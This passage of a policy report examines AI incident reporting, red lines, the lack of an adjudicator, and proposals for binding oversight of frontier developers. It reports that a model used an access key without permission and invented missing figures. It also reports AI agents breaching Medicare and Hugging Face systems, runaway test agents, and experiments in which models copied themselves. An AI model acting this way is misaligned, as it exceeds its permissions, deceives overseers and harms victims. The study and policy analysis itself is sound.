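The dilemma may explain some shorter delays. By 17 September several Australian officials knew about the breach, and any of them could have called the AI Safety Institute, but nobody did for two days. In May the OpenAI staff who saw the message board may have assumed somebody more senior was dealing with it, or they may have thought it unimportant.

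There is better evidence that companies had reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery of at least three of the six smaller cases to 25 May, 114 days before OpenAI published them. These cases were minor enough to describe without much investigation. In one, a model used someone's access key without permission, then invented the figures it had failed to find.

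However, a company determined to hide the Medicare breach could have said nothing, since Services Australia might never have noticed. OpenAI wrote to the agency and offered to brief its security staff. A message to a public inbox is a quiet way to report a breach, but OpenAI may have chosen it out of clumsiness rather than to avoid attention. Organisations can also disclose embarrassing incidents, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it published an account of its own runaway test agents within a week of discovering them.

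Neither explanation accounts for the time before anyone noticed. OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach for up to 55 of the 84 days. Searching old records is slow and expensive, and the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review. By October it was monitoring models in real time during training, and it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Public anger probably caused some of that improvement, because after September a late report would have hurt OpenAI more than an early one.

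The dates also suggest that a victim's ability to notice an attack strongly affects how soon the public hears about it. The public heard about the Hugging Face attack three days after it ended, but waited about 14 weeks to hear about the Medicare breach and at least 13 weeks to hear about the earliest of Anthropic's incidents. The comparison is rough, because a large attack is easier to notice and harder to keep quiet.

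This evidence suggests that reports were late more because companies detected incidents slowly and were free to delay than because they hoped somebody else would speak. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian inquiry that telling the authorities was at their discretion. Without a deadline, a company that honestly wants more facts before reporting can delay for a month.

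### One channel for incident reports

OpenAI introduced its own reporting process on 16 September. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for a simple case and 12 for one that needs a little investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify somebody outside the company, have no fixed timetable, so the people who most urgently need to know could wait longest. Kwon's later promise to notify victims before OpenAI has all the facts would fix this if the company wrote it into the process with a deadline.

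Australia intends to make reporting compulsory. Its review recommended that the government consider deadlines for reporting misbehaving models as well as cyberattacks, and ways to encourage reports of near misses. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* describes a new regulator that would enforce the rules and work with the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

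The review also asked officials to consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. This might make developers more careful, but it could also make employees afraid to record near misses. The review therefore suggested legal protection for people who report incidents. The protection should depend on reporting quickly. Otherwise, a company could wait until a journalist called before reporting the incident and claiming protection.

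Few countries are ready to receive these reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that at most seven (fewer than 30 per cent) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It calls for coordinated reporting across borders. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for Australia's review also mentions work on common global standards. With a shared form, a developer whose agents have reached systems in 20 countries could send every government the same facts on the same day.

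A single channel creates a single point of failure. The only copy of the Medicare email, for example, sat unread for a day and a half. A central office could also misjudge a report, or stay silent because publication would embarrass its minister. And a collection of unpublished security flaws would be an attractive target for thieves.

These are good reasons not to rely on one inbox, but not everybody has to share the responsibility. A developer could send each report to the victim, the victim's national cyber agency and a named incident office at the same time. The office would have to acknowledge the report within 24 hours; otherwise, the developer would call a named deputy. The office could publish a short notice within 30 days unless it gave a parliamentary committee written reasons for waiting. The office would not need to store the technical details of a flaw, which could stay with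 the victim and the cyber agency.

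## Red lines for AI and the missing adjudicator

An office that receives incident reports will eventually have to decide whether an incident was an ordinary fault or something that should never happen. Many scientists and politicians want governments to define the second category in advance by agreeing on red lines, which are capabilities, behaviours or uses of AI that are unacceptable in all circumstances. Somebody must also decide when a red line has been crossed, but none of the main declarations specifies who should do this.

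### The declarations and their deadlines

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should:

- be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people explicitly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
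- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented these lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. The scientists also wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. They acknowledged that the tests needed for such proof did not exist yet. A follow-up proposal, Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would have developers give this proof to their own country's authorities. An American and a Chinese authority could therefore reach opposite conclusions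 about similar models.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (CeSIA and The Future Society, 2025) asked governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The organisers give examples of possible lines, such as a ban on AI control of nuclear launches, but endorse none of them. This probably made the call easier to sign, but it left diplomats with the hardest part, agreeing on what the lines should be.

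The organisers hoped that countries would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and that a UN meeting in July would define a fuller set. They hoped that a UN resolution or a group of ministers would then invite or launch treaty negotiations by the end of the year, so even complete success would only have started work on a treaty.

At the start of December, no such agreement was close. GDN Online reported that the July meeting was not intended to forge a treaty. In September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. There the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Trump told the General Assembly that the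 United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has since proposed a new deadline. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

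Talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, give some idea of how likely countries are to agree on red lines for AI. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by 2026. Two days before he spoke in Barbados, countries agreed only to keep talking for two more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). But some of the Beijing lines may be easier to agree on, because military powers want autonomous weapons, while governments have little obvious reason to want a model that copies itself without permission.

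On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

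Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea, according to VandeHei and Allen. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact or insist on a vaguer one. Burnham hopes to get the compact signed at a summit Britain will host in November 2027, but he conceded that the world needs to move faster than that, CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports.

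The principle is already popular. Chinese President Xi Jinping said at the White House in September that AI must always be under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Leaders can agree on that statement and still disagree about how it applies to any particular model.

### What has to happen after a line is declared

A red line changes what developers do only if its definition can be tested and a breach can be detected and attributed to whoever is responsible. Somebody must then rule that it was a breach, and a consequence must follow.

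The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how each step can fail. The Beijing scientists had said that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", but they did not define "serious". Hugging Face detected the intrusion but needed OpenAI's records to attribute it. METR reviewed the attack, but nobody asked it to rule on whether the attack had crossed a red line, and OpenAI chose the consequences itself.

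Attribution will be harder when anyone can download the model. If a criminal removes its safeguards and lets it run uncontrolled, the developer, the criminal and the company renting out the computers may each blame the others. The table shows how far each declaration goes. The Global Call column draws on both the signed text and its organisers' explanations.

| What the line needs | Beijing statement | Global Call | Burnham's compact |
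|---|---|---|---|
| Testable definition | Five lines in words, with tests to follow | Examples only | A principle and four guardrails |
| Detection | Registration of large models and training runs | Audits, perhaps by an international body | Incident reports and independent checks |
| Attribution | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ruling | An international audit of each country's rules | Perhaps the same international body | Nobody named |
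| Consequence | Loss of market access for countries that fail the audit | Penalties under national law | None named |

Developers' own thresholds are more detailed than these texts, but the company itself decides whether a threshold has been reached. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for independent verification as well as red lines, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

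### The claim that models had crossed the line

In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI models had crossed the red line on copying themselves. Their paper, by Pan, Dai and colleagues, was titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. The models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), were free to download and less capable than the best models of the time.

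The researchers connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer holding its own files. They told it to replicate itself and left it to work without help. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of the model was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. With so few trials, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent, but even one success shows the task was possible.

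Critics pointed out that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed and that the models were following an instruction. A short script could also copy files and start a program. The models already had their own files and a suitable computer. An AI system trying to spread against its developer's wishes might have to steal its files from a protected network, pay for computing power and avoid being shut down.

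These are good reasons to doubt that the models were dangerous, but the models may still have crossed the line. The Beijing scientists had said that no system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers gave approval but no assistance. If a system crosses the line only by copying itself with neither, the experiment did not directly show that. But the line concerns what a system is *able* to do, and a model that can copy itself when a researcher asks could probably do so for someone who had stolen it. Both readings are reasonable, and nobody had the authority to choose between them.

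Neither company withdrew its model. A judge's order to do so would have achieved little, because people had been downloading the models for months. A ruling on a downloadable model has to come before its release.

Later evaluators tested the component tasks of self-replication instead of asking a yes-or-no question. *RepliBench*, published by AISI researchers in April 2025 (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), divides self-replication into 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model out of a simple security system. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions. Models struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. The researchers concluded that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of self-replication,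 but that their abilities were improving rapidly.

By the end of 2025, AISI reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent. The tests were simplified, but the models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. AISI's approach is more informative than a single verdict because it shows which obstacles remain. It would also make a better red line. For example, governments could agree that no developer may release a model that passes the hardest version of every group of tests. They would still need someone to run the tests and declare the result.

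### Judges for nuclear and chemical weapons

The Global Call's organisers suggest an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency's board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken its agreement with the agency. No member has a veto, and most decisions need only a simple majority.

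In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites. By November 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years. The agency's board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. It sent the case to the UN Security Council the following February, and Iran responded by ending the wider inspections it had been allowing voluntarily. The council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

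The board ruled against Iran again on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Much of the case concerned undeclared work from about two decades earlier. Israel bombed Iran the next day, in an attack it had prepared well before the vote. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The board could establish a breach, but it did not control what other governments did afterwards.

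The investigation of chemical attacks in Syria failed in a different way. From 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could say whether somebody had used chemical weapons there, but not who. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with the power to name the culprits. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. On 26 October 2017 it held the government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

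Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed three attempts in less than four weeks to extend the team's mandate, and the team closed that November. One of Russia's complaints was that the investigators had never visited the town. They had judged it too dangerous, but the lack of access made their finding easier to attack.

In June 2018 the members of the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. The vote required a two-thirds majority, and no country had a veto. The new investigators blamed Syria's air force for three attacks in March 2017. The members didn't penalise Syria until April 2021, four years after the attacks, and the penalty was mild: they suspended its voting rights in the organisation.

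For AI, the cases suggest that a judge should have a right of access that does not depend on the accused's cooperation, since Iran could withdraw access it had granted voluntarily. The voting rule matters just as much, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers and each can veto any Security Council resolution. If the council had to renew an AI investigator's mandate, either country could block the renewal after an embarrassing finding. A majority vote among treaty members would be safer, although a powerful country could refuse to join the treaty.

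A veto can also help enforcement. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. When Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, Russia and China rejected its legality but could not veto the return of sanctions, because they needed to win a vote to stop it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped found IDAIS, prefers another approach. According to UNB, he suggested that UN oversight could resemble the International Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinates safety standards among national regulators. Countries might accept this more readily because their own officials would inspect the AI models. The arrangement would work badly if a regulator was protecting a national champion, or if a ruling was needed within days on an incident affecting several countries.

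### Can red lines work without a judge?

Supporters of simple declarations can point to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. It has no court, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Even so, most countries gave up anti-personnel mines, and legal trade in them almost disappeared, because governments did not want to be seen using a weapon that maims children. A red line for AI might create a similar stigma, leading engineers to refuse to build certain systems and investors to refuse to fund them.

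Declarations can also help rivals coordinate. In the earlier two-developer example, each did better to delay only if the other was more than 50 per cent likely to delay too. A well-known red line could raise each developer's estimate of that likelihood above 50 per cent, even if nobody enforced it. IDAIS describes its lines as a coordination mechanism.

But stigma depends on people seeing the breach. People can see the damage a mine does, but only the developer may know that a model can copy itself. The Biological Weapons Convention, another of the Global Call's precedents, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining. The treaty may still have restrained other countries.

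Coordination also requires people to agree on what they have seen. If a model crosses a red line and each of five governments independently has an 80 per cent chance of recognising this, the chance that all five do is only about 33 per cent. A judge they all trusted could give them the same answer on the same day, even without any power to punish.

Syria is the usual example of the damage done by an unpunished breach. In August 2012 President Obama said using chemical weapons would cross a red line. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States did not strike. Instead Syria agreed to surrender its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. The threat achieved something, but chemical attacks continued, and Syria's government had reason to think it could survive the consequences. Few other governments followed Syria in using chemical weapons, which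 suggests that the general taboo was stronger than its enforcement in Syria.

False alarms may weaken an AI red line as much as unpunished breaches do. After the Fudan paper, some people believed that models had crossed a red line and nothing had happened, while others concluded that the line was meaningless. A respected adjudicator could have said that the models had shown a limited form of the ability, and specified what result would count as a breach. This would have protected the line without punishing anybody.

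### Lines for a crisis, and a channel to Beijing

Chatham House, a London policy institute, proposes a more modest use of red lines. Governments would agree in advance on red lines for particular crises, and crossing one would trigger prepared procedures. If an AI system helped someone design a biological weapon, for example, countries might begin sharing reports of the threat. They could do this without first agreeing on a comprehensive treaty.

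The institute also recommends drafting agreements before there is the political will to sign them. Officials had a draft amendment on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Domestically, governments could give themselves emergency powers, such as the power to demand data or temporarily restrict a system, that activate automatically under defined conditions, and courts and published records would limit abuse.

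This is a sensible way to save time, which may be short. In June 2026, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) relayed a warning from scientists in the same series of dialogues that groups with little technical skill could gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. But Chatham House does not name a body to decide whether a breach has activated the procedures. It suggests that safety institutes act as technical authorities and that countries investigate and attribute incidents together. It also concedes that using a prepared agreement would depend on political will at the time. The World Health Organization's declarations had the same weakness, since governments could delay acting on them.

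The United States and China have created one tool for such a crisis. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi in Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' announcements side by side, and they are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

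The channel could be most useful for attribution. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and damages a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A quick message from Washington could explain what had happened, help the hospital stop the agent and reduce the danger of retaliation. This would require little trust between the two governments, because both would want to avoid an accidental conflict.

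But the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, as InfoCom, a Greek technology site, points out. Nothing in the announcements obliges either government to report an embarrassing incident or to answer the other's call. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments also announced no inspectors and no procedure for settling a dispute. If Washington said that an AI agent had escaped by accident and Beijing did not believe it, the channel would let them discuss it sooner, but they would still need a third party to examine the evidence.

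## Proposals to make monitoring and responses binding

In the United States, AI developers have begun to let third parties examine their evidence, but only by invitation. The proposals of late 2026 differ in how far they would make these examinations mandatory and in what would happen after a bad finding.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company promises to:

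- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they do not hack other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that any faults are put right.

On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls, all by 31 December (CNA, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the companies only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

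The dates make it easier to notice when a company does nothing. But the accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out, and it contains no penalties. Trump calls it "morally binding". A company that falsely told investors it was complying might face legal action, but it could avoid that risk by saying little. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

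Trump's AI task force, under Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study of risks from hacking, biology and loss of control over models. The accord allows that its steps may later become law, so the task force could recommend such legislation.

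Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). One important question is what happens until a fault is fixed. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes it, but the accord sets no deadline and does not require the company to hold back the model in the meantime.

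### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits a company once a year could easily miss a model that it trains and uses between visits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed evaluators who would stay inside the company, check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks.

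Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic on these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrow categories of information. METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed. Newer evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

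OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

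A right to publish is less useful if the company can remove the evidence. One example is METR's November report on Anthropic's doubled pace of progress, a separate project from the embedded work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the public had to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had also seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "understates" the acceleration.

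Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to replicate it. The concern is fair, but the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. A regulator bound to secrecy could read the full version without revealing it to rivals.

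Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The evaluator METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from them, but they let it use their models for free. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites METR's disclosure that this free access and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some METR staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

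Anthropic says an evaluator should own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Yet Anthropic's first embedded partner was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. An evaluator with that much joint business would stand to lose a lot of money if it fell out with the company.

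Evaluators openly acknowledge that their bargaining position is weak. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five working days and got four, although a voluntary standard in the field states that at least 20 are often necessary. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit to OpenAI. They stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. That admission is a strong argument for giving evaluators a legal right of access.

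Changing who pays the monitors could also help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the audit firms that measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less.

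The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which change mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's intentions, and only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, which leaves few to choose from at random. Still, a levy on developers, paid to an agency that picks the evaluators, would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

### Amodei's outline for a law

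In November Amodei went further and called for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details.

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
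- Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help build later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- An agency such as CAISSI would set capability thresholds. A company could not train or release a model beyond them unless its safety had improved to match.

The assessments would give authorities more information while a company is training a model, when existing reporting laws provide little. Mowshowitz asks who would audit them, and doubts that anyone could write a requirement that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. The power to block therefore matters because a regulator could refuse to let a company proceed if its assessment lacked substance.

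Critics say such laws would burden small firms. Amodei would exempt them, and Anthropic's June policy framework shows how. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. At the chip prices assumed earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which plenty of start-ups could afford, so small firms would be exempt mainly because of the revenue and spending thresholds. The weakness is that a small company with a cheap but dangerous model would also be exempt.

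David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that suit it and hold back its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, similarly argues that rules for companies with many lawyers let those companies write them and, in Freedom Bunker's words, "close the club behind them". Exempting start-ups does not fully answer this objection, because a start-up may grow until the rules apply to it. Large developers could also help to write tests that their own models happen to pass. The agency should therefore publish its criteria and bar developers' staff from voting on them.

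Sacks's reply to the September essay raised product liability as an alternative. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses this debate. Amodei would keep liability but does not think it is enough, because it deters a company only up to the value of what the company can lose. A company worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from causing $10 trillion of damage than from causing $1 trillion.

### How the 60- to 90-day wait would work

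Most triggers take effect only after somebody shows that a model is dangerous. Under Amodei's proposal, the company waits first, without needing an alarming test result. This approach is useful when tests are often wrong, and the wait is a small enough burden for a developer to accept.

In the earlier example of a developer that trains a new model every 13 weeks, Anthropic's 14-day wait reduced research output by less than 4 per cent. A 60-day wait would reduce it by about 15 per cent and a 90-day wait by about 23 per cent. The 90-day wait would end only a day before the next model was ready, so a model would hardly ever help build its immediate successor.

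Once the wait ends, however, the developer may go ahead unless the agency acts, so an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by being slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this flaw in another framework, under which CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The strength of this kind of check depends on the agency's capacity, and ModelTalk mentions $10 million for CAISI. Congress could require the developer to wait until the agency approves in writing, and let the developer appeal if the agency takes too long.

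Somebody also has to decide whether a model is "much more capable". Amodei's essay gives no values for its capability thresholds, and if the law gave none here, the developer would make the first judgement. The developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If "much more capable" meant able to complete tasks twice as long as the previous model could, a developer whose models each improved by 50 per cent would never have to wait, although its third new model could handle tasks more than three times as long as the original could. Each new model should therefore be compared with the last one that completed a wait. The second new model, at 2.25 times the original, would then trigger a wait.

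Even careful measurement may not show whether a threshold has been reached. Infobae reports that METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at between 1.3 and 3 times, which includes values below and above the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold. A law could avoid much of this dispute by presuming that every model from a new frontier training run is much more capable, unless the agency rules otherwise.

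The length of the wait would be open to lobbying. Under a draft executive order in May 2026, the government would have asked for 90 days of access to models before release. The version Trump signed in June reduced this to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes pushback from the industry, including Sacks, between the two versions.

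Le Pogam mainly objects that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could block it. An official might use that power to punish a company for its politics. But American officials already slowed two developers' releases in the summer of 2026 without any agreed rule. A law could limit this power by requiring written reasons, ending each order after a month unless the agency renews it, and allowing court appeals.

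In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity objects that fear of self-improving AI could lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI, which researchers have done for years. He supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development. Amodei similarly distinguishes AI that assists researchers from AI that builds its successor alone, but his proposed waiting period would restrict both. A narrower rule would let a new model help with research immediately if people approved each important step, though compliance would be harder to check than under a ban with an end date.

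Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a milder response. The government would specify the level at which automated research becomes a severe risk, then give companies that exceeded it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not sure that even this would do more good than harm, and worry that officials or a few large companies could misuse a new regulator. Incentives would be less open to abuse than a power to forbid, but a company that expected to win the race might turn them down.

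### Would rivals abroad catch up?

If the United States slows down alone, Chinese developers might overtake it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on American research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back releases might even preserve it.

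A single 90-day wait could shorten the lead over China by at most about three months, even if research stopped and China continued at full speed. Repeated waits would be more dangerous under those assumptions, but in practice research would continue with older models, and Chinese developers would probably slow somewhat too. These are estimates of how companies would behave in a situation nobody has observed, so it would be sensible to measure the lead regularly.

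Amodei also wants to make it harder for China to catch up. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills he supports that would tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Such controls give a government more room to slow its own developers, but they also give China a reason to distrust any invitation to slow down together.

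### An industry-funded body and OpenAI's proposals

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. American stockbrokers have had something similar for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a private organisation funded mainly by fees and fines from its members, which it can expel. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and a government agency approves the authority's rules and hears appeals.

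An AI body with the same legal backing could demand evidence and make binding rulings, and it could pay experts salaries that a government agency might struggle to match. Without that backing, developers could leave as soon as they disliked a ruling. Because members fund the body, they may also press for lenient standards. A levy fixed by law would give them less influence than a subscription they could withhold.

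OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) judges Amodei's plan more detailed and more explicit about limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google and others. OpenAI's November essay describes two reviews of a model, one before staff use it and one before release. These are good points to stop a model because the company already has to make a decision at each. But OpenAI would be reviewing itself. A federal law could keep both reviews and require an outside body's approval at each.

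### Bills in Congress

Congress has enacted none of the stricter proposals, including the AI Kill Switch Act. An effort to make safety reviews mandatory was blocked in September. An emergency power to shut down models could limit the damage from a model running in its developer's data centres, but would do little about copies that other people had downloaded. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced to be considered again.

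Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Casar argues that slowing down is not enough and that the law must forbid AI "too powerful for humans to control". If no amount of preparation could keep such a system under control, he is right that a 90-day wait would only postpone the disaster. Amodei replies that a ban is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the system first and because he believes developers can make it safe. He promises to stop if he changes his mind, but this leaves the judgement with him.

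Of these proposals, a ban has the clearest response, but it still needs someone to monitor compliance and someone to rule on violations. Defining what is banned may be especially difficult. Since September the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, and Business Standard notes that Trump's order asked for a federal definition within 60 days. A developer could also approach a banned capability gradually, without any one model that everyone agreed had reached it. Amodei's thresholds could complement a ban by stopping a developer while it is still some way from the banned capability.

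### Exchanging response plans

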